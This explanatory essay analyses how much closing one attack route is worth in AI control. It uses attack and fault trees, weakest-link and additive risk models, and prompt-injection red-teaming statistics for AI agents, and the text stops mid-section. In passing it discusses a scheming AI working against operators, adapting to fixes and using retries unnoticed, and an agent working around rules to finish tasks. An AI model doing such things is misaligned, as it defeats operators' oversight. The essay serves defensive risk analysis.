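# What closing one attack route is worth in AI control while others stay open

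## What does it mean to close one attack route, and how is the gain measured?

AI control is the practice of limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it works against the people who run it. It differs from alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that people would endorse, because control measures have to work even if alignment fails. In other engineering fields, "control" means regulating a running system so that it behaves as intended despite disturbances. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) starts from that meaning, then distinguishes a harder case in which the system is highly capable and may try to undermine its controls. Common control tools include monitors that read the system's inputs and outputs, filters that block some outputs, limits on what the system can access, and people who can intervene.

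A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on a company's machines, is an ordinary example. To be useful, it needs access to code, passwords and often live data. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that the coding agent Cursor accidentally wiped a company's database in nine seconds. People who work on AI control want to know how much damage the same access would allow if someone, or the AI system itself, were trying to cause it.

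The attacker is whoever is trying to cause the damage. It may be the AI system, pursuing a goal its operators do not share, or an outsider who hijacks the system by planting instructions in an email or web page that it reads. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a framework for arguing that an AI system is safe enough to deploy, makes a deliberately pessimistic assumption about both, that some of the models and users pursue the best strategy open to them for causing a catastrophe. An adaptive attacker learns what the operators have defended and changes its choice of attack accordingly.

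An attack route (or attack vector) is one way an attacker could cause a given harm. For example, a coding agent could destroy a database by issuing the delete command, by writing code that deletes the data when the company later runs it, or by persuading an employee to delete it. If the company revokes the agent's permission to delete anything, it closes the first route but leaves the other two open. How much safer the company becomes depends on those two routes as well as on the fix.

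### Routes and layers

Attack trees are a standard way for security engineers to draw the routes to an attacker's goal. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches. In his example, a thief can get into a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or arranging for a faulty installation and coming back later. Any of these is enough, so Schneier calls this branching an OR node. At an AND node, every step must succeed. To overhear the combination, for example, the thief has to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it.

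Attack routes are alternatives (joined by OR), so the attacker needs only one open route. A single route can have several safeguards, called layers, which must all fail (joined by AND) before the harm occurs. On the agent's direct route to the database, the layers might be a permission check, an automatic monitor and a human who approves each deletion. A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through.

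How much protection a set of safeguards gives depends on how they are arranged, which people often overlook when they count them. If three safeguards each let through 10% of attacks and all three are on the only route, together they let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one attack in a thousand, provided that they fail independently (often they do not). If they are spread over three routes, one on each, they let through one attack in ten whichever route the attacker takes. A strong safeguard can make up for a weak one on the same route, but it does not stop attacks that take a different route.

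Some safeguards cover several routes. For example, a backup that the agent cannot reach limits the damage from a deleted database, however the deletion happened. It therefore helps to check which routes a fix affects before crediting its benefit to only one.

### Attack success rates

Developers test a system's defences with a red team, which is a group of people or programs that attack the system. The result is usually an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of tested harmful goals, that get past the defences.

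Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a large exercise of this kind in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, 464 participants tried to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios included 15 with coding agents. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. They hijacked every model at least once, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, explains in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such contests are useful because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to the target, so a fixed list of known attacks soon stops being a fair test.

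Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it to the judges, and they submitted only 67,634 attacks for scoring. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted. In most scenarios, a success also required the agent's final answer to hide what had happened, so an attack that did the damage but left a visible trace counted as a failure. Participants saw more of the agent's conversation than a real outsider normally would, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for this kind of single-turn attack. However, a small group of skilled participants had an outsized influence on the results, and an average over all participants may well understate what the best of them could do.

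Whether the attacker adapts and how many tries it gets can change the measured success rate even more. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports tests of both on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The strongest attack from the existing test suite succeeded 11% of the time. After a red team developed new attacks for that model, the strongest succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team had held back from development. Separately, CAISI's staff repeated attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every case had carried the same independent 57% chance on each try, at least one of the 25 tries would have succeeded in almost every case. Some cases must therefore have resisted repeated attacks, while in others the attack succeeded quickly.

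Those five tasks also differed enormously in how much damage a success would do. One was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and another was stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. An average success rate weights the two equally, which is a good reason to measure a fix in terms of loss.

### The marginal value of a fix

Expected loss is the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its cost, added up over all the outcomes. The marginal value of a fix is the expected loss before the fix minus the expected loss after it, with everything else left as it is. For a fix that closes a route completely, write *S* for the set of routes now open and *L*(*S*) for the expected loss with those routes open. Closing route *i* is then worth

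*V* = *L*(*S*) − *L*(*S* without *i*).

The other open routes appear in both terms, so the value of a fix depends on them. An operator can't assume that a fix will be worth as much on one system as it was on another.

Schneier's safe example shows this in dollars, using the attacker's cost as a proxy for the defender's risk. For a thief without special equipment, the cheapest attack is to bribe the person who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. When the owner pays that person more, the cost of a bribe rises to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the thief can hire thugs and make threats for that amount. The owner has made bribery $60,000 more expensive but gained only $40,000 of protection. If the thugs had charged $25,000, the gain would have been $5,000.

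The value also depends on how the attacker chooses. Paying staff more to make them harder to bribe does not stop a thief who was always going to cut the safe open. Schneier notes that organised criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, while bored graduate students usually avoid bribery and blackmail. An operator who tests a fix only against old attacks is measuring its value against an attacker who does not adapt, and may greatly overestimate it, as CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% illustrates.

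The gain also depends on the number of tries. If a route succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a fix halves *p* from 0.02 to 0.01, no other route exists, and the harm can happen only once and counts as one unit.

| Tries | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Value of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
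| 10 | 0.183 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.867 | 0.634 | 0.233 |
| 1,000 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.00004 |

The same fix helps a little against an attacker with one try, a lot against one with a hundred, and almost nothing against one with a thousand. This pattern applies to harms that can happen only once. If each success does new damage, such as when every hijacked agent leaks another customer's records, the benefit of the fix keeps growing with the number of tries.

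### Closing a route, making it harder, making it conspicuous

People use "fixing" a route to mean different things. Closing a route fully means reducing its success probability to zero, for instance by making sure the agent has no path to the database. Making a route harder lowers that probability but leaves it above zero. A third kind of fix doesn't change the chance that any single attempt succeeds, but makes it more likely that somebody notices the attempt.

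Tests alone can rarely show whether a route is closed or just much harder to use. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic found no successful attacks on browser agents running its Claude Opus 5 model in 129 test scenarios. This is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a fair random sample, it would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 2.3%. On a more general test from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. To be confident that a route is closed, an operator needs both a run of failed attacks and a reason why the route cannot work, such as the attacker lacking the required access.

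Noticing pays off mainly by limiting the number of tries. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, the operators notice a failed try with probability *d*, and once they notice they shut the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

With *p* at 0.02 and no detection, a patient attacker is practically certain to get in eventually. If the operators notice one failed try in ten, the attacker's chance drops to about 17%. Halving *p* as well lowers it to about 9%, though without detection, halving *p* would not have helped against this attacker. Each kind of fix can therefore make the other more valuable.

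All this assumes that detection leads to an effective response. An outsider whom the operators lock out may return under another name. Cursor wiped the database in nine seconds, which is too fast for a person to read an alert and act on it. On a route that fast, detection helps only if an automatic check holds the command back or the company can restore what it lost.

Developers bring such estimates together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. In the version Clymer and colleagues propose, the developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed deployment period is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. For the control part, a red team tries to list the strategies available to the AI system and its users and to show that each fails against the existing safeguards. Clymer and colleagues concede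 that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy. Residual risk, the risk left after the fixes made so far, therefore includes routes nobody has listed. The threshold applies to total risk, so a fix helps the case only by as much as it lowers that total.

### Three routes and three models

A hypothetical system has three known routes to the same harm. An attempt on route A succeeds with probability 0.30, on route B with probability 0.20, and on route C with probability 0.05. Each success causes one unit of loss, so one attempt on A has an expected loss of 0.30. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and those for A and B are well above the rates in the competition.

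The value of closing A is still undetermined, because the three probabilities apply only when the attacker tries a route. They leave out how often it tries each route, whether it can switch, whether it gets a second attempt, and which safeguards lie behind each number. Three models fill these gaps in different ways. In the weakest-link model, the open route that is best for the attacker sets the risk. In the additive model, each open route contributes its own share of risk, and each fix removes roughly that share. In the correlated-layer model, the safeguards on a single route tend to fail on the same cases, so multiplying their miss rates understates the route's risk.

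## When is closing one route worth nothing?

If an attacker can choose any open route, closing one it would not have used changes nothing. Economists worked out this logic for groups of people who defend something together. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) considered two people who put efforts *x*₁ and *x*₂ into keeping a computer system working. The chance that it keeps working depends on how their efforts combine. Varian took three ways of combining them from earlier work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer and illustrated each with a city wall.

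| Case | Combined effort | Varian's wall | One defender with many routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | One wall, as strong as all the builders' work put together | Protection on any route lowers the risk |
| Weakest link | min(*x*₁, *x*₂) | A wall of uneven height, as good as its lowest point | The attacker takes the least protected route |
| Best shot | max(*x*₁, *x*₂) | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | The strongest layer on a route decides, and weaker ones add nothing |

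A company that controls all its own defences doesn't face the problem that mainly interested Varian, free riding, where people leave the work to others. It is like the imaginary planner in Varian's paper who sets everybody's effort for the common good. In the weakest-link case, this planner makes all the efforts equal, because anything above the lowest adds no security. Raising security by one unit then takes an extra unit of effort everywhere, at a cost of *c*₁ + *c*₂. In the total-effort case, the planner can add the extra unit wherever it is cheapest. A company with twenty equally weak routes would have to improve all twenty before it gained anything in the weakest-link case.

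### An attacker who knows the odds

Suppose that the attacker in the three-route system knows the success rates (0.30 on A, 0.20 on B and 0.05 on C) and makes a single attempt. It will use the best route still open, so the expected loss is simply the largest success probability among the open routes:

*L*(*S*) = max *pᵢ*, for *i* in *S*.

| Fix | Risk before | Risk after | Value of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
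| Close A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Close B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Close B, with A already closed | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Close A, with B already closed | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Close C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Close C, with A and B already closed | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

Route A had a success rate of 0.30, but closing it gains only 0.10, because the attacker falls back on B. Closing B alone gains nothing, because the attacker still uses A. Once A is closed, though, closing B gains 0.15. Closing both routes therefore gains 0.25, although their separate gains add up to only 0.10. Economists call the two closures complements, because making one increases the value of the other.

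A team that tests each fix separately on the original system and keeps only those that lower the risk will therefore discard the fix for B. If B also had a success rate of 0.30, closing either route alone would gain nothing, and the team might discard both fixes even though together they are worth 0.25.

The team could also put too much work into A. As long as B stays open, lowering A's success rate from 0.30 to 0.20 helps exactly as much as closing A. If the last part of the work on A takes a lot of effort, it makes sense to deal with B first.

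### Repeated tries

The first fix is worth even less if the attacker can keep trying. With 20 independent tries on the best route and no penalty for failing, the risk is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 0.999, while A is open. Closing A lowers it only to 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 0.988. Closing B as well lowers it to 0.642, and closing C removes the rest. Almost all the reduction comes from the second and third fixes, and the largest part comes from closing C, which looked like the least important route.

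Real retries help attackers less than independent tries would, because in some cases the attack fails however often it is repeated, as in CAISI's repeated attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time, compared with about 38% if the tries had been independent. The gap widens with more tries. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, where independent tries would have reached 99%.

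A fix can therefore keep part of its value. VentureBeat reported an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so the safeguards still lowered the success rate by 21.5 percentage points. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times. A company that runs the model in both settings would gain little from protecting the coding environment further if an attacker can choose between them.

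Detection can restore the value of a fix by cutting the tries short. As before, the operators notice a failed try with probability *d* and then shut the attacker out. If *q* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) is the chance that a try fails unnoticed, an attacker with at most *n* tries succeeds with probability

*p*(1 − *q*ⁿ) / (1 − *q*).

For 20 tries, the results are:

| Chance of noticing a failed try | Risk with all routes open | Risk with A closed | Value of closing A |
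|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

If the defender notices just one failed try in ten, closing A becomes about nine times as valuable. Its value is then roughly what it was against an attacker with a single try.

The table assumes that detection works equally well on every route. Suppose instead that the operators notice every failed try on A but none on B. The attacker can make 19 unnoticed tries on B, then use the last try on A, and succeed with probability 0.990. Closing A now lowers that probability by only about 0.001, even though a single try on A is still the most likely to succeed. To find the attacker's best route, an operator has to know both how often one try works and how many tries each route allows.

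### Ten defences that stop nothing

So far we have assumed that the attacker uses whatever route is left, however poor. But many attackers would give up if an attack took more effort than it was worth. In a short section on adversaries, Varian shows that the outcome can depend on which side finds effort less of a burden relative to what it stands to gain. If that side is the defender, it does just enough to make the attacker give up. Otherwise the defender has to do everything it can, and the attacker keeps pushing.

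Böhme and Moore (2010) model a profit-seeking attacker with many possible routes, in what they call the iterated weakest link. In the full version, the defender can add defences over several rounds, after seeing which route the attacker uses. The one-shot version, in which the defender has to choose all defences in advance, is enough to show why a fix can be worth nothing.

The defender owns something that earns 50 per round, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. There are 25 possible attacks, and a successful one transfers 25 from the defender to the attacker. The cheapest attack costs the attacker 15, the next 16, and so on up to 39. Each defence blocks one attack completely. The defender blocks the cheapest attacks first, so with *k* defences in place, the cheapest one left costs 15 + *k*. The attacker attacks if this is no more than 25, so it attacks when there are ten defences but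 not when there are eleven.

Each defence costs 1, and each pair of defences adds 0.1 because the two interfere with each other. Eleven defences form 55 pairs, so they cost 11 + 0.1 × 55, or 16.5. They prevent a loss of 25, which gives the 51.5% return on security spending that Böhme and Moore report.

| Defences | Cheapest attack left | Attack? | Cost of defences | What the defender keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
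| 0 | 15 | Yes | 0 | 25 |
| 5 | 20 | Yes | 6 | 19 |
| 10 | 25 | Yes | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| 11 | 26 | No | 16.5 | 33.5 |
| 12 | 27 | No | 18.6 | 31.4 |

A defender who closes only ten routes is worse off than one who closes none. The eleventh defence costs 2 and saves 25, but only because the other ten are already in place. The defender can then safely leave the remaining fourteen routes open, since the attacker has nothing to gain by using them. This is more encouraging than the three-route example, in which the risk disappears only when every route is closed.

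This depends on the defender knowing which attacks are cheapest. When Böhme and Moore let the true costs of attacks differ a little from the expected ones, the defender does best with twelve defences, and attacks still happen in 2.4% of rounds. When the costs are very uncertain, the defender does best to buy no defences and suffer an attack every round. Fifteen defences would cost 25.5, which is more than the defender would lose to the attack, so covering enough routes isn't worth the money for a defender who can't tell which ones matter.

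Giving up can be rational in other models too. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, studied a defender who has to hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. With many fronts, the defender's expected gain can be zero even if it has an advantage on each of them, and it sometimes surrenders without any effort. In the version of this contest in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018), a defender with four fronts has a positive expected gain only if it values winning more than three times as much as the attacker does.

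It's not obvious what an AI system that works against its operators would lose by attempting an attack. It doesn't spend money on its attempts, so the main deterrent is probably the risk of being caught and losing its chance to try again later. If that risk doesn't deter it, closing routes won't make it stop while any route stays open, and the operators are in the same position as in the three-route example.

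### A simulation with 5,000 defenders

*Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) found a similar threshold in a simulation of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. The simulation had 5,000 companies, 50 criminal groups and 200 insurers, and used industry data to set the companies' wealth, the ransoms and the recovery costs. At the start, the average company had a 28% chance of stopping an attack. In each round, a company invested in security, bought insurance or did neither, whichever minimised its own expected loss. Each criminal group picked 100 companies at random and attacked those it expected to profit from.

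When the companies were free to decide how much to spend on security, they lost everything in all 100 runs. Hastings and Sethumadhavan then required each company to spend at least 1% of its wealth on security every round. The companies still ended up with nothing, but this time most of the money went on security instead of ransoms. When the minimum was 2%, the attacks soon stopped, and the companies kept a sizeable part of their wealth while spending less on security overall.

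The difference came from timing. Under both rules, the average company eventually had a better than 70% chance of stopping an attack, but this took about 600 rounds at 1% and only about ten at 2%. At 1%, the criminals could live off small, poorly protected companies long enough to outlast the strong ones, which kept paying for security until they had nothing left. At 2%, attacks became too expensive before the criminals had built up any wealth. Hastings and Sethumadhavan conclude that security is a weakest-link game, which they note they had not built into the simulation.

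This supports the idea that a little protection can be worth nothing when a little more would be decisive, like the difference between ten defences and eleven. It is weaker evidence about attack routes, because the weak links in the simulation are companies rather than routes, and a single number stands for all of a company's security. The criminals also know only the average level of protection, so they can't look for the weakest company. The companies have no income in the main version. When their wealth grows by 1% or more per round, they outgrow their losses even though their security falls to zero. Hastings and Sethumadhavan say the simulation is not a realistic picture of the world, so the 2% figure shouldn't be taken as a recommendation for any real company.

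### Are well-built systems chains?

Hoepman, a computer scientist, argues in *The Weakest Link Fallacy* that the popular saying that security is only as strong as its weakest link is wrong, because engineers build secure systems with spare capacity, as they do planes and bridges, rather than as chains. A plane can land safely after losing an engine. A house may have a burglar alarm as well as locks, so a burglar who breaks the weakest lock still has to get past the alarm. Hoepman prefers to compare security to a wall that people shoot at, which usually needs several holes before anyone can crawl through.

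Hoepman is right that one safeguard can fail without letting the attacker in, but the attacker can still choose which door to try. He says the house is as weak as its weakest lock combined with the alarm, which is still a weakest-link rule, applied to whole routes instead of single safeguards. In the three-route example, an alarm that stops half of all otherwise successful attacks would lower the success rates to 0.15, 0.10 and 0.025. Closing A would then cut the attacker's success rate by 0.05, and closing B alone would still not reduce it. Planes and bridges are also a doubtful comparison, because their parts mostly fail by accident, while an attacker looks for the combination of failures that will let it in.

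Hoepman's examples do show the advantage of safeguards that cover every route. The alarm is worth 0.15 with all three routes open and 0.10 after A is closed, so it helps whichever route the attacker prefers, as a backup does. *Secure or Insure* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) adds backups and similar measures to Varian's three cases, and in its model these measures help their owner however weak the other defences are.

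Another of Hoepman's examples is relevant to retries. A payment system can record every transaction, spot a cloned card and put its number on a blacklist that all card readers check. The criminal can then abuse the card for only a short time, even though the fault that allowed cloning remains.

### What the attacker knows, wants and can find

The best-route calculation assumes that the attacker knows each route's success rate. If it knows nothing and picks an open route at random, the risk is the average of the three success rates, 0.183. Closing A lowers the risk to 0.125, and closing B lowers it to 0.175. Closing C raises it to 0.25, because the attacker no longer wastes attempts on a route that rarely works. Unpunished retries help such an attacker learn which routes work, which is another reason to limit them.

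Kovenock and colleagues had 96 students take turns attacking and defending four targets. Both sides divided their tokens among the targets without seeing the other's choice, and the attacker needed to win only one target. In one version, whoever put more tokens on a target won it, and the attacker's best strategy was to pick a single target at random. Attackers went for at most one target 81% to 89% of the time. In the other version, extra tokens only raised the chance of winning, and attackers should have spread their tokens over all four targets, but more than half the time they still attacked at most one. This seems to have cost them money, although the difference nearly disappears when the heaviest spenders are included.

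The students therefore behaved partly as the weakest-link model assumes. They concentrated on one target, even when they would have done better to spread out, but they could not pick the weakest one. An operator that keeps its defences secret may therefore gain something from fixes that would be worthless against a fully informed attacker. Counting on this for long would be risky, because an adaptive attacker learns which target is weakest.

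The calculation also assumes that every route gives the attacker the same gain and the defender the same loss. Grossklags and colleagues describe a "weakest-target" game in which the attacker harms only the least protected party. Within one company, the targets might be databases. Suppose route A leads to a database worth one unit to the company, route B leads to one worth three, and the attacker values them equally. The attacker will use A, at an expected loss of 0.30. If the company closes A, the attacker moves to B and the expected loss rises to 0.60. Closing A alone leaves the company worse off, so it should have started with B or closed both routes together.

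Finally, in the model, the attacker finds its next-best route without effort. Some real attackers do find one quickly. When British banks introduced PINs, for example, fraudsters moved to foreign cash machines and online purchases. Others run the same attack on thousands of victims and never look for a second route into any of them. If an attacker who loses A finds B only half the time and otherwise gives up, closing A lowers the risk from 0.30 to 0.10, twice the reduction in the original calculation. If the attacker never finds another route, closing A removes the full 0.30.

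## When does each closed route lower the risk by itself?

If a careless agent might delete a database by issuing the wrong command, revoking its delete permission prevents that accident without making the agent more likely to write faulty code. The additive model describes failures like these, which don't shift to other routes when one is closed.

Suppose that each of the three routes gets one trial, and that the trials are independent, so a failure on one route makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The system escapes harm only if nothing goes wrong on any route, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.532. The risk is the remainder, 0.468. In general,

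*L*(*S*) = 1 − ∏ (1 − *pᵢ*), for *i* in *S*.

Closing A lowers the risk to 0.24, closing B to 0.335 and closing C to 0.44. The table compares these reductions with those for the two attackers from the last section, who each make a single attempt.

| Fix | Each route tried once | Attacker takes the best open route | Attacker picks an open route at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close A | 0.228 | 0.10 | 0.058 |
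| Close B | 0.133 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Close C | 0.028 | 0 | −0.067 |

Closing any route lowers the risk when the attacker tries each route once. The random attacker also ignores how strong the defences are, but it always attempts one of the open routes. If it instead picked one of the three routes at random and gave up if that route was closed, closing A, B or C would lower the risk by 0.10, 0.067 or 0.017, a third of each route's success rate. Risk is additive when attempts on a closed route are dropped rather than moved to another route.

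The order of the fixes still matters a little. Closing a route helps only when no other open route would have caused the harm anyway, so the gain grows as the other routes close. Closing C lowers the risk by 0.028 if it comes first and by 0.05 if it comes last. The gains from closing each of the three routes alone add up to 0.389. This is 0.079 less than the total risk because there is a 0.079 chance that two or more routes fail together, in which case closing only one would not prevent the harm.

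### When a plain sum is good enough

Adding the success rates is simpler, but 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.05 is 0.55, about 18% above the exact risk, because the sum counts cases where several routes would succeed more than once. If each rate were a tenth as large, the sum would be 0.055 and the exact risk 0.0542, a difference of less than 2%. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual by Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), explains that the sum never understates the risk, and that for two independent failures it is accurate when both probabilities are below about 0.1. With many routes, the sum is accurate only if the total is small too. Fifty routes at 0.05 each add up to 2.5, which can't be a probability, while the exact risk is 0.92.

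If every failure does new damage, the risks from the routes add exactly. Suppose a company runs a coding agent 10,000 times a month, and the failure rates per run are a thousandth of those in the example. The company should expect 5.5 accidents a month, and closing A prevents three of them whether or not B and C are closed. But if only the first accident matters, for example because the company can lose its database only once, closing A only lowers the monthly chance of losing it from 0.996 to 0.918.

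### Pricing a fix with a fault tree

Reliability engineers have long used fault trees to put a value on a single fix. A fault tree works like Schneier's attack tree, but it has an unwanted event (the top event) at the root and failures with probabilities on the branches. Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that a risk calculation early in the Apollo programme gave such a low chance of sending astronauts to the moon and back that NASA lost interest in quantifying risk until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry adopted the approach after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

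Analysts reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event. Suppose that a single automatic monitor covers routes A and B:

- Route A causes harm if the agent issues a destructive command (probability 0.6) while the monitor is down (0.5).
- Route B causes harm if the agent writes destructive code (0.4) while the monitor is down (0.5).
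- Route C causes harm if an employee follows bad advice from the agent (0.05).

Each line is one minimal cut set, and multiplying the probabilities within it gives 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, as before. Combining these with the product formula again gives 0.468, which is now slightly higher than the exact risk of 0.411 because A and B depend on the same monitor. Smith, Wood and colleagues (2011) use the product formula by default in *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-On Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Version 8*, the manual for software that the US nuclear regulator developed, and describe it as an upper bound for trees of this kind.

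Importance measures show how much each failure matters. Write *F* for the risk as it stands, *F*(0) for the risk if one failure could never happen, and *F*(1) for the risk if that failure were certain, with all the other probabilities unchanged. Two common measures are

risk reduction worth = *F* − *F*(0)

Birnbaum importance = *F*(1) − *F*(0).

Risk reduction worth is the marginal value of a complete fix, although some analysts report it as the ratio *F*/*F*(0). Birnbaum importance is the rate at which the risk changes with the failure's probability. If the failures are independent, risk reduction worth equals Birnbaum importance times the failure's probability.

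| Failure | Probability | Birnbaum importance | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent issues a destructive command (A) | 0.6 | 0.285 | 0.171 |
| Agent writes destructive code (B) | 0.4 | 0.190 | 0.076 |
| Monitor is down (A and B) | 0.5 | 0.722 | 0.361 |
| Employee follows bad advice (C) | 0.05 | 0.620 | 0.031 |

A monitor that never went down would be worth more than twice as much as closing A. Birnbaum importance can also be used to value partial fixes. For example, reducing the monitor's downtime from 0.5 to 0.4 would lower the risk by 0.1 × 0.722, or about 0.072. The employee has a high Birnbaum importance but a low risk reduction worth, so training staff would lower the risk only a little now, but the risk would rise quickly if they became more careless.

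In many of the analyses that Stamatelatos and colleagues draw on, fewer than 20% of the failures in the tree accounted for more than 90% of the risk. Failures often differed in importance by a factor of ten or more, so even rough data gave a usable ranking.

These measures have two weaknesses when the system at risk is an AI agent. They change one probability and hold the rest constant, which is wrong if an attacker reacts to the fix by trying another route more often. They also cover only the failures that somebody thought to put in the tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a calculated risk of one in a billion or less generally means the analysts have missed more likely ways to fail. They advise leaving out unforeseen human actions because the possibilities are almost unlimited. Much of what an AI agent could do wrong is of this kind. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*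 (2025) similarly says that fault trees can fall short because AI systems can create new ways to fail. There are few methods for estimating the likelihood of even the known ones, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). A fault tree for an AI agent is therefore probably more useful for finding out which routes share a safeguard than for calculating the total risk.

### Criminals who attack millions of people

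Human attackers can also come close to the additive model if they attack too many people to study anyone's defences. Florêncio and Herley (2013) made this argument in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* to explain why most people who ignore security advice come to no harm. In one survey they cite, 90% of users shared passwords across accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates put the share of users whose accounts were hijacked each year below 5%. If attackers were looking for every user's weakest link, far more users should have been victims.

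Their answer is that there are too few attackers for that. An attacker who wants money chooses one method and tries it on a huge number of people. If user *i* falls for method *k* with probability *pᵢ*(*k*) and is worth *Gᵢ* to the attacker, the expected profit is

*U*(*k*) = (1 − *s*) ∑ *pᵢ*(*k*) *Gᵢ* − *C*(*k*),

where the sum runs over all the users attacked, *s* is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, and *C*(*k*) is the cost of the whole campaign. The attacker's income depends on how well all these people defend themselves together, much like the total-effort case in Varian's paper.

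Florêncio and Herley consider an attack on bank accounts that hold $100 and have the owner's dog's name as the password. If 1% of customers use their dog's name, and an automated search can find the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%, the attack opens one account in a million. The attacker earns a hundredth of a cent per person attacked, or a ten-thousandth of a cent if a hundred criminals have the same idea and share the money. Because most customers chose other passwords, the attack isn't worth running, and the people with bad passwords are safe.

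The sum in this argument is over users, whereas the additive model sums over one defender's routes, but Florêncio and Herley also use the product formula, 1 − ∏ (1 − *p*), for a single user facing many kinds of mass attack. If one user picks a better password, their risk from password guessing falls, and no criminal changes method because of it. If everyone did so, password guessing would stop paying and criminals would look for the next most profitable method. The additive model therefore works better for one person's fix than for one that everyone adopts.

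The percentages in the dog's-name example are invented, and Florêncio and Herley infer the attackers' economics mainly from how little harm users suffer. Fraud detection by banks could explain much of this low harm, as Florêncio and Herley recognise by including it in the formula. They also leave out attackers who know their victim, want something other than money, or target a particular person.

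In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley considers it absurd to tell two billion internet users that they must block every possible attack, since almost any single security measure would then be worthless. Even two million attackers would be outnumbered a thousand to one. But he accepts the strict rule in high-assurance settings, where a failure is unacceptable. Criminals need to expect a gain greater than the cost of the attack, unless the target is infinitely valuable or attacks are free. Herley notes that neither is ever literally true, but the closer a target comes to those extremes, the more reason an attacker has to try its defences one by one. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that attackers who put effort into each victim have to choose unusually valuable ones, so a few rich targets may need to worry about their weakest link while most people don't.

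### Which AI failures are additive?

Careless mistakes by AI agents are the clearest case. An agent that misreads an instruction has no plan that another agent could continue through a route that is still open. Mass attacks by outsiders may be similar. A criminal who plants instructions on a web page, hoping that thousands of agents will read it, is unlikely to redesign the attack because one company has closed a route.

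An agent might get around a rule because the rule keeps it from finishing its task. If the operators block one workaround, the agent may try another in the same run, which makes the fix worth less than the additive model predicts. But the agents are doing different tasks, and most of them never run into that rule, so the attempts don't all move to the same alternative.

Planned subversion fits the additive model worst, because an AI system that pursues the same harmful aim in every run can adapt to each fix. Its attempts cost it no money, and the systems it can reach may be very valuable. This case is therefore close to Herley's high-assurance exception.

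How often AI systems fail carelessly rather than consistently is partly an empirical question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models repeatedly on the same tasks, usually at least 30 times each, and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

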